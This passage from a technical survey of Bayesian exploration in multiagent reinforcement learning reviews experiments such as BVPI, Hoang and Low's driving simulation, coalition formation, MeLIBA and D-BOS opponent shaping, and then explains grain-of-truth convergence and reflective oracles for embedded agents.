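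In Opt In or Out, the game with the safe payoff of 6 described above, the first agent decides whether to enter the state where both agents have to choose the same action. The game comes from earlier work on agents that already know the game they are playing. In *Sequential Optimality and Coordination in Multiagent Systems*, Boutilier (1999) added the state of the agents' coordination method, such as what they have learned about each other, to the state used in planning. Agents can then estimate how soon they would solve a coordination problem to decide whether it is worth entering.

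In the learning version, each action may have the opposite effect. When this happens 5% of the time, two agents that try to match fail 9.5% of the time, so entering is worth 8.1 on average, compared with 6 for staying out. When actions have the opposite effect about 11% of the time, entering is worth about 6.1, so the two policies are almost equally good.

The table shows how many of the 30 runs ended in an optimal policy or equilibrium, and which of the two methods collected more discounted reward.

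| Problem | Discount factor | BVPI | WoLF-PHC | More reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty game, −20 | 0.95 | 25 | 30 | BVPI |
| Penalty game, −20 | 0.75 | 21 | 30 | WoLF-PHC |
| Penalty game, −100, informative priors for BVPI | 0.95 | At most 7 | 30 | BVPI |
| Chain World | 0.99 | 7 | 0 | BVPI |
| Chain World | 0.75 | 3 | 2 | BVPI |
| Opt In or Out, 5% noise | 0.99 | 18 | 1 | BVPI |
| Opt In or Out, 5% noise | 0.75 | 15 | 17 | BVPI |

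At the higher noise level, WoLF-PHC always learned to stay out. BVPI learned to enter in 10 runs at 0.99 and in 13 at 0.75. In the other runs, its agents still learned to match. An agent that always tries to stay out enters by accident about 11% of the time, which gives it some practice at matching. BVPI again earned at least as much as WoLF-PHC overall.

These results suggest that BVPI's advantage is greatest when the agents need several correct moves in a row to find a reward. They are weaker evidence for the value of beliefs over partners, because WoLF-PHC has no environment model, and a model alone made a large difference in the single-agent experiments. A learner with a single best-guess model and fictitious play would have been a useful comparison, but the paper doesn't include one.

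The Bayesian methods also took more computation. In the repeated games, BOL took up to 25 times as long as BVPI, though still only half a millisecond per step. BVPI was about as fast as the other methods. In the larger games, BVPI took about 0.15 milliseconds to choose an action, roughly 8 times as long as WoLF-PHC in Chain World and 24 times as long in Opt In or Out. These times are negligible, but the games have two agents and at most six states, and the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents.

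### When a worse equilibrium is good enough

Earlier research on these games counted a run as a success if it ended in an optimal equilibrium. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier argue that this ignores the rewards agents lose while learning. In their view, a Bayesian agent that ends in a suboptimal equilibrium has willingly accepted that risk after weighing the benefits of learning against those losses.

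The argument depends on the discount factor. Suppose two agents in the penalty game mismatch for the first $m$ rounds and then earn 10 a round forever. This beats earning 2 a round from the start if

$$k + (10 - k)\,\gamma^m > 2,$$

where $k$ is the penalty.

| Mean penalty | Discount factor | Most mismatches that later coordination can repay |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | 0.95 | 6 |
| −20 | 0.75 | 1 |
| −100 | 0.95 | 1 |
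| −100 | 0.75 | 0 |

With a penalty of −100, two early mismatches are enough to make the good equilibrium not worth pursuing, even at a discount factor of 0.95. Agents that don't yet know each other's choices can easily mismatch twice, so they seem to have been reasonably cautious in the 22 and 23 runs that ended in the safe equilibrium.

Caution can be optimal even when the agents know the game and can agree on their strategies in advance. In an example from Garrido-Merchán, a victim is behind one of two doors, and two rescuers each receive a private signal that is right 80% of the time. They score 10 if both choose the right door and −10 if both choose the wrong one. If choosing different doors scores −20, following their signals gives an expected score of −0.4, while both going to a door agreed in advance gives 0, so they do best to ignore their signals. If choosing different doors scores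 only −2, following the signals is better, with an expected score of 5.36.

Without discounting, the comparison can reverse. Agents that mismatched for 100 rounds at −20 each and then coordinated for 400 rounds would total 2,000, twice as much as from the safe equilibrium. At a discount factor of 0.95, the same history totals about −400, against 40 for playing safe. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier acknowledge that optimistic exploration may be justified if the aim is a high average reward over an unlimited time. Whether their agents or the optimistic ones did better therefore depends partly on how much the designer cares about the first few dozen rounds.

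But discounting doesn't excuse every poor result. The runs in which BVPI reached no equilibrium are failures because at least one agent could have earned more by changing only its own action. The agents may have tried an action too rarely to correct an underestimate of its reward, which can also happen when a single agent uses VPI. BVPI's results in Chain World are also hard to defend at a discount factor of 0.99. Always moving forward is worth about 736 from the start, and always taking the quick payoff is worth about 162, yet BVPI missed the better policy in 23 of 30 runs. At 0.75 the two policies are worth about 8.0 and 6.5, so missing the better one loses much less reward.

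Agents that stay in the safe equilibrium of the penalty game may also be too cautious, because leaving it sacrifices less reward than the table suggests. While B plays safe, A can play a0 without a penalty, and the agents lose only the 2 they would have earned each round. Suppose they have played safe for 50 rounds, and B knows the payoffs, uses fictitious play and started with a count of one for each of A's actions. B will switch to b0 after seeing a0 12 times. At a discount factor of 0.95, leading B to b0 is worth $0.95^{12} \times 200 = 108$, compared with 40 for staying. At 0.75, it is worth only 1.3, compared with 8.

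Claus and Boutilier pointed out in 1998 that such a detour can be worthwhile, and that heavy discounting can rule it out. The detour carries some risk, because if B tries to lead towards b2 at the same time, the agents collide and lose 20 a round. An agent with fictitious play beliefs never weighs that risk, because after 50 safe rounds it expects B to keep playing safe about 96% of the time, however often it plays a0 itself.

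## Other agents that learn and respond

Pulling a lever doesn't change the rewards it gives, but another agent may react to being tested, so an experiment can destroy the opportunity it was meant to explore.

This can happen in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns nothing. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the agent considers two types of opponent. An unconditional cooperator always cooperates, while a punisher cooperates until the agent defects once, then defects forever.

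While the agent cooperates, both types do the same thing, so its belief never changes. It earns 3 a round, for a discounted total of 30. Defecting would tell the two types apart. Against an unconditional cooperator, the agent could keep defecting for a total of 50. Against a punisher, it would earn 5 once and 1 a round from then on, for a total of 14. If the agent gives the unconditional cooperator a probability of $p$, defecting pays when

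$$50p + 14(1-p) > 30,$$

which means $p$ above about 0.44. Waiting doesn't help, because cooperation never produces any evidence.

At $p = 0.3$, being told the opponent's type would raise the agent's expected total by $0.3 \times (50 - 30) = 6$, but finding out by defecting would lower it by 5.2.

The agent loses much less by testing the opponent if the opponent forgives. Suppose the second type plays tit-for-tat, copying the agent's previous move. The agent can defect once, cooperate in the next round while it observes the opponent's response, and then defect forever only if the opponent is still cooperating. This plan is worth 48.2 against an unconditional cooperator and 29.3 against tit-for-tat, so it is better than always cooperating if $p$ is above about 4%.

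An agent that includes the history in its state can find these plans with the Bellman equation for beliefs. To this agent, the punisher looks much like the trap model, in which one pull ended all reward. The VPI rule does worse because it assumes optimal play after the current round. It values cooperating with an unconditional cooperator at $3 + 0.9 \times 50 = 48$, as if the agent would know its opponent's type by the next round. When the opponent is either the punisher or the unconditional cooperator, an agent using the rule defects only if $p$ is above about 0.78. At $p = 0.6$, it therefore cooperates and gets 30, although defecting is worth 35.6.

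### Types, parameters and nested beliefs

The example uses a type-based model, which is a finite list of behaviours with a probability for each. *Deep Interactive Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Learning* (Zintgraf, Devlin and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a popular way to model other agents. An expert can write the list, or a program can learn it from data. The agent updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule after each move. If the list is short, a few moves may be enough to identify the opponent's behaviour, but the list may not include it.

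Hoang and Low allow infinitely many behaviours in *A General Framework for Interacting Bayes-Optimally with Self-Interested Agents*. They describe an opponent by a set of parameters $\lambda$, such as a driver's reaction time, with any prior $b(\lambda)$. If the opponent has taken action $v$ in state $s$ a total of $n_{s,v}$ times, the posterior is

$$b'(\lambda) \propto b(\lambda) \prod_{s,v} P(v \mid s, \lambda)^{n_{s,v}}.$$

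The agent has to store only the prior and the counts. If the opponent reacts to recent events, the state includes them.

The agent plans before play begins, much as in BEETLE, but with functions built from the opponent's action probabilities instead of polynomials. The number of functions grows doubly exponentially with the planning horizon, so Hoang and Low use similar approximations. The method assumes the agent knows the rules of the environment and is unsure only about its opponent.

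Interactive POMDPs, which Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi proposed in 2005, also represent what the opponent believes. A POMDP is an MDP whose state the agent cannot see directly. In an interactive POMDP, the hidden state includes a model of the other agent, with its own beliefs and goals. After each round, the agent

1. solves the other agent's decision problem under each candidate model to predict what it would have done,
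2. reweights the models by how well they explain what the agent has observed, and
3. updates the beliefs inside each model to reflect what the other agent would have seen.

The other agent may also be modelling the first one, and this nesting of models could go on forever. In practice, researchers limit it to a finite number of levels. A level-0 agent treats others as part of the environment, a level-1 agent models others as level-0 agents, and so on.

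An agent with fictitious play beliefs is roughly at level 0. In the penalty game, it never considers playing a0 for 12 rounds to lead its partner to the better equilibrium. A level-1 agent can find this plan because the state it plans over includes its partner's counts. But if both agents are at level 1, each expects the other to follow, and they may try to lead each other to different equilibria.

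Each level also adds computation. If an agent considers ten models at every level, a level-3 agent must solve more than 1,000 planning problems before it can solve its own.

### Driving among unknown drivers

Hoang and Low tested their method on a simulated crossing, inspired by a near miss between two driverless cars in a 2007 competition. Each car has six possible positions and five speeds, which gives 900 states. The learning car can speed up, slow down or hold its speed. It loses 1 per step, gains 50 for crossing and loses 250 for a collision, so a 1% risk of a collision reduces the expected reward as much as waiting two and a half steps.

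The other driver follows a standard traffic model with four unknown parameters: acceleration, braking, reaction time and carelessness. Separate Dirichlet counts for every state would need 3,600 free parameters.

The learning car faced 100 randomly generated drivers, with 20 runs of 100 steps against each. It did significantly better than a car that used the average value of each parameter, and closed about half the gap between that car and one given the true parameters. Most of the remaining gap came from driving slowly at the start, while it was still learning how the other driver behaved. The learning car also did better than BVPI, the 2003 method, which had to use separate counts.

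Hoang and Low also used Chain World and the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above. In the prisoner's dilemma, the opponent's choice depended on both players' previous moves. This class of opponents includes the punisher and the unconditional cooperator. Their method beat BVPI and two non-Bayesian learners in both games. It took 1.74 hours for all the prisoner's dilemma runs, compared with 4 hours for BVPI, but it also needed a few hours of planning in advance.

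In all three tests, the opponents came from the distribution the agent used as its prior, which favours a method designed to use a prior well. The opponents reacted to the agent but didn't learn about it.

### Choosing partners

A contractor who can hire a familiar plumber or try an unknown one faces the same choice as the agent with two levers. The main difference is that the plumber has to agree. *Sequential Decision Making in Repeated Coalition Formation under Uncertainty* (Chalkiadakis and Boutilier, 2008) applies VPI to this problem. Each agent has a fixed type that represents its abilities. In every round, the agents negotiate over who works together, what they do and how they split the proceeds. Each agent then sees only its own team's result and updates its beliefs about its teammates.

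To value an agreement, an agent averages its share of the proceeds over its teammates' possible types, then adds the VPI of learning those types. Unlike BVPI, which sampled games but used one average partner, this version gives agents a reason to explore when they are unsure about each other.

In the main experiment, ten agents formed software companies that bid for large, medium or small projects. They knew each other's jobs but not how good the others were. Every agent in a run used the same method, and each run lasted 500 rounds with a discount factor of 0.985. Agents using VPI earned 67% of the discounted reward that fully informed agents earned when they started with uniform priors, and 76.6% when they started with priors that the paper calls misinformed. Agents using any other method earned at most 51.7%.

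The second result is less surprising given that the misinformed priors assigned each agent's true quality a probability of 0.3, close to the 0.33 or 0.25 that a uniform prior over three or four levels would assign.

The longer 2010 paper by Chalkiadakis and Boutilier adds a version with five agents. The table shows the average reward in the last 50 rounds as a percentage of what fully informed agents earned.

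| Agents and prior | VPI | Assume the most likely types | No value for information | One-step lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five, uniform | 50 | 92 | 28 | 29 |
| Five, misinformed | 46 | 41 | 35 | 27 |
| Ten, uniform | 77 | 70 | 62 | 40 |
| Ten, misinformed | 74 | 55 | 58 | 43 |

VPI came first in three cases, but in the case with five agents and uniform priors it fell far behind an agent that assumed the most likely types. A small change in that agent's beliefs could make it switch to a completely different team, which worked as a crude form of exploration.

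VPI may also have explored too little. This version calculates the value of information for a single round, however long the agents will keep working together. With the two levers, it would try the unknown one only if model A had a probability above 0.29. At a discount factor of 0.985, the exact threshold is about 0.012.

Lookahead did badly because it had to predict which agreements the other agents would reach next. It also took more than 25 hours per run with ten agents, compared with about 12 minutes for VPI.

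Agents using VPI earned their reward without learning everyone's abilities. At the end of the runs with ten agents and misinformed priors, most agents still put more than half their probability on wrong types for most of the others. It may not be worth finding out exactly how bad an unpromising possible partner is.

What the agents did learn helped them in new tasks. In another experiment, five bandits spent 400 rounds on petty crimes, then had 100 rounds in which three of them could rob a train together. When the bandits didn't know which task would come next, those using VPI earned about 155,000 in the final phase, compared with about 66,000 for those that ignored the value of information.

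In these experiments, an agent's abilities stayed the same however often others tested them. The other agents' beliefs and offers did change, but the VPI calculation included no prediction of how they would change.

### Exploring as a team

When all the agents share a goal, they can plan their experiments together. Teacy, Chalkiadakis and colleagues, in *Decentralized Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Online Agent Collaboration* (2012), used the value of perfect information (VPI) to do this. In their main test, six drones patrol a road divided into five regions. Two neighbouring drones must patrol a region at the same time to observe a vehicle there. Each region's reward falls by 1 per step for each active drone on its borders, whichever way the drone flies, and rises by 30 after every three observations. The drones therefore have to complete several coordinated patrols at a loss before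 they discover that patrolling is worthwhile.

A single planner would have to consider 4,860 combinations of states and actions. Teacy and colleagues split the problem by region, with at most 108 combinations in each. They keep a separate belief for each region and add a VPI to the value of every joint action by that region's two drones. The drones then exchange messages to find the combination of actions with the highest total across all regions.

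A non-Bayesian method that explored at random 20% of the time never learned to observe the vehicle within 4,000 steps. If each drone explores independently and is equally likely to choose each of three actions, two neighbours that usually stay idle will patrol the same region by chance only about once in 225 steps. The Bayesian team with an environment model did better than the non-Bayesian method for every prior tested. A version of Bayesian Q-learning also did better overall, though its results depended more on the prior.

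The model-based team took about 11 seconds to choose each action, compared with 0.2 seconds for Bayesian Q-learning and 0.04 seconds for the rival. Over 4,000 steps, this adds up to about 12 hours for the model-based team, 13 minutes for Bayesian Q-learning and 3 minutes for the rival. Teacy and colleagues argue that the extra computation is worthwhile when each trial uses a real aircraft.

Teacy and colleagues also found an error in the 1998 formula for calculating VPI in Bayesian Q-learning, and proved a corrected version. One term in the published formula uses the action's own mean where it should use the difference between that mean and the competing action's mean. As a result, adding the same amount to every action's value changes the VPI, though it shouldn't, because the differences between actions stay the same. The formula can even give a negative VPI. If the 1998 experiments used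 the formula as printed, their VPI scores may not represent the rule accurately.

### Beliefs learned by neural networks

Zintgraf and colleagues' method, MeLIBA, trains a neural network to form beliefs about other agents, much as variBAD does for environments. During training, the agent plays against many opponents drawn from a population, which acts as its prior. One network takes the history of play as input and outputs a probability distribution over two sets of numbers, one representing the opponent's lasting character and the other its current state of mind. It is trained by predicting the opponent's future actions. A second network uses this distribution to select the agent's actions.

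MeLIBA was tested on the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, each earns 1. If only one swerves, it earns nothing and the other earns 8. If neither swerves, both lose 1. The opponent swerves only after the agent has swerved once, twice or three times in a row, depending on the opponent's type. The best plan is to swerve until the opponent does too, which reveals its type, and then to repeatedly swerve only as many times as that type requires before driving straight when the opponent swerves.

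Over 13 undiscounted rounds, this plan earns 49, 33 or 25 against the three types. An agent that knew the type from the start could not earn more, because it would have to swerve the same number of times. Learning about the opponent therefore loses no reward here, unlike with the punisher.

MeLIBA and RL² both learned the best plan. A version of MeLIBA without the changing state of mind did worse, because it couldn't track how often the agent had swerved. A method that gave its policy a single sample from the belief instead of the whole distribution did worse still. A single sample doesn't show how uncertain the belief is, and the small size of the network's description may also have contributed.

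In the second test, the agent and a partner collect coloured coins and take them to matching banks. Some partners collect only one colour, so the agent should work out which colour that is and concentrate on the other colours. The three methods that learned to predict the partner's actions scored between 10.0 and 10.2. RL², which learned from reward alone, scored 7.7, and a policy that couldn't adapt to its partner scored 1.3. Using the whole distribution gave no advantage over using a single sample this time.

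All these opponents followed fixed programs, and their memories were reset after each game. Zintgraf and colleagues note that modelling an opponent that learns across games would require a prior over learning methods, which they left for future work.

### Shaping what others believe

An agent's actions also give other agents information about it. In games with hidden roles, such as Avalon, a spy's vote may reveal its role. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) introduces D-BOS, a method for training an agent to take this into account. It is a form of opponent shaping, in which an agent considers how its behaviour will change what others learn. D-BOS tracks only each observer's belief about the agent's role, whereas earlier methods calculated how the opponent's whole neural network would change.

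The observer updates this belief by Bayes' rule. Suppose it thinks that a player is equally likely to be a spy or loyal, and that spies reject a proposed team 60% of the time and loyal players 30%. A rejection raises the probability that the player is a spy to 67%. If spies learned to reject 40% of teams, and the observer knew this, a rejection would raise the probability only to 57%.

D-BOS learns how much reward tends to follow each combination of beliefs. It then adjusts the agent's policy to steer observers towards beliefs that lead to higher reward, looking up to five updates ahead. The agent may end up hiding its role from enemies and revealing it to allies. A previous method, BBM, rewarded the agent for concealment at every step.

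The table shows win rates in Avalon and in Rescue-the-General, a larger game with hidden roles.

| Method | Avalon | Rescue-the-General |
|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 0.343 | 0.101 |
| BBM | 0.243 | 0.047 |
| D-BOS, one update ahead | 0.363 | 0.185 |
| D-BOS, three updates ahead | 0.423 | 0.205 |
| D-BOS, five updates ahead | 0.413 | 0.066 |
| D-BOS, one update ahead, separate estimate for each observer | 0.557 | – |

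Modelling the observers separately gave the clearest gain. Looking further ahead helped less than the paper suggests. The best result in Avalon used only one update, and the lead in Rescue-the-General was smaller than its standard error of 0.138. In a third game, where roles kept changing, D-BOS did only slightly better than no shaping.

Sane and colleagues prove a bound that may explain the poor result at five updates. If the agent misjudges the logarithm of each action's probability by at most $\varepsilon$, its error about an observer's belief after $k$ updates is at most $2k\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the bound rises from 0.2 after one update to 1 after five, where the largest possible error is 2.

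All the opponents trained alongside the agent, so these results don't show whether the strategies would work against opponents it hasn't trained with. D-BOS helps an agent influence what other agents believe, which is a different problem from exploration. It doesn't calculate what the agent could gain by learning about them.

### When every player optimizes

When several agents learn about each other, they may not all be able to predict each other correctly. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that they can in repeated games if each agent knows its own payoffs, sees every move and plays a best response to its beliefs. Each agent's beliefs must also contain a grain of truth, meaning that they give positive probability to what the others are actually doing. The agents' predictions then converge to the truth, and their play comes close to a Nash equilibrium.

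*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains why the predictions converge. If the true behaviour has a prior probability of $w$, the agent gives every sequence of events at least $w$ times its true probability. The agent's total prediction error over an unlimited future is then at most proportional to $\log(1/w)$. Lowering the prior from 1% to 0.01% only doubles this limit. The limit still holds if the opponent's behaviour keeps changing, as long as the agent considered that pattern of change possible.

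The convergence applies only to what actually happens. Suppose two agents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma each think that the other is a punisher with probability 0.7 and an unconditional cooperator with probability 0.3. Both cooperate forever. If both are really unconditional cooperators, each predicts every move correctly but is still wrong about what a defection would provoke. Two punishers would play the same way, and they would be in a Nash equilibrium because cooperating forever earns 30 and defecting against a punisher earns only 14. An agent that knew the other was an unconditional cooperator could have earned 50 by always defecting.

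A grain of truth is hard to guarantee when every player optimizes. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. A best response is a definite choice unless both options look equally good. If both players always made definite choices and both beliefs contained a grain of truth, each player would eventually predict nearly every move and win nearly every round. They can't both win the same round, so at least one player's belief must rule out the other's actual strategy.

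John Nachbar proved in 1997 that similar conflicts arise in many repeated games. Roughly, if the players consider similar and sufficiently varied sets of strategies, at least one player's best response will be a strategy that its opponent cannot learn to predict.

Adding the missing strategy to the set doesn't solve the problem. Meulemans and colleagues explain that if agent 2 starts to consider agent 1's actual strategy, agent 2's best response may change, possibly to a strategy agent 1 hasn't considered. If agent 1 then adds that strategy to its beliefs, its own best response may change, and so on. The agents need sets of strategies that already contain the best responses to beliefs over those same sets.

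Even a very large set of environment models can leave out environments that contain other learning agents. For example, AIXI has a prior over computable environments, but AIXI itself isn't computable, so the prior gives no probability to an environment that contains another AIXI.

### Constructions with a grain of truth

Benja Fallenstein and colleagues provided a solution in 2015 with reflective oracles. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it, such as whether a program outputs 1 with a probability above one half.

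The oracle can avoid contradictions on such questions because it may answer at random when the probability is exactly one half. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with a probability above one half, then does the opposite of the answer. A definite yes or no would be wrong. But if the oracle says yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half, which is the case where a random answer is allowed. Matching pennies has the same solution, since each player shows heads half the time in equilibrium.

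In 2016, Jan Leike and colleagues used these oracles to define a set of environments large enough to include other agents that are Bayes-optimal over the same set, which gives each agent a grain of truth. They also showed that a program can approximate some reflective oracles by repeatedly revising its answers, though it cannot determine when an answer is final.

Meulemans and colleagues extend this to embedded agents, which treat themselves as part of the world they are predicting. Each of the agent's candidate models describes a whole universe and predicts both the agent's actions and its observations. The agent's choices can therefore be evidence about other agents that think similarly.

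In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, an agent does better by defecting if its choice is independent of the other player's. But suppose the agent thinks the other player will make the same choice as it does with probability $q$, whether it cooperates or defects. The expected payoff is then $3q$ for cooperating and $q + 5(1-q)$ for defecting, so cooperating is better if $q$ is above 5/7, or about 71%. The agent would therefore cooperate with an exact copy of itself.

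This reasoning follows evidential decision theory, which evaluates an action by what it would indicate about the world. Causal decision theory evaluates an action only by what it would cause, and recommends defecting even against a copy. The theorems don't establish which theory is right. Meulemans and colleagues adopt evidential decision theory partly because it allows new ways to cooperate, and partly because current AI models also predict actions and observations together.

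In the framework of Meulemans and colleagues, the expectation that other agents are similar comes from the prior instead of being simply assumed. The prior gives more weight to universes with shorter descriptions, and the description of a universe with two copies of the same program needs to include that program only once. They prove that under such a prior, an agent's own policy always carries some information about its environment. The theorem doesn't show that this information is enough to make cooperation worthwhile in a particular game.

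The convergence results assume a grain of truth. Under this assumption, the agents approach a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent responds almost optimally to its own beliefs about itself and the others. They approach an equilibrium based on their true similarities only under additional conditions. To supply the grain of truth, Meulemans and colleagues extend reflective oracles to embedded agents. As an alternative, they prove that there is a predictor that can reason about universes whose inhabitants use the same predictor. Neither construction is a practical algorithm.

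Two agents that cooperate unconditionally can stay in a subjective equilibrium forever if each believes the other might punish defection, because neither has a reason to defect and learn that the other would not punish it.
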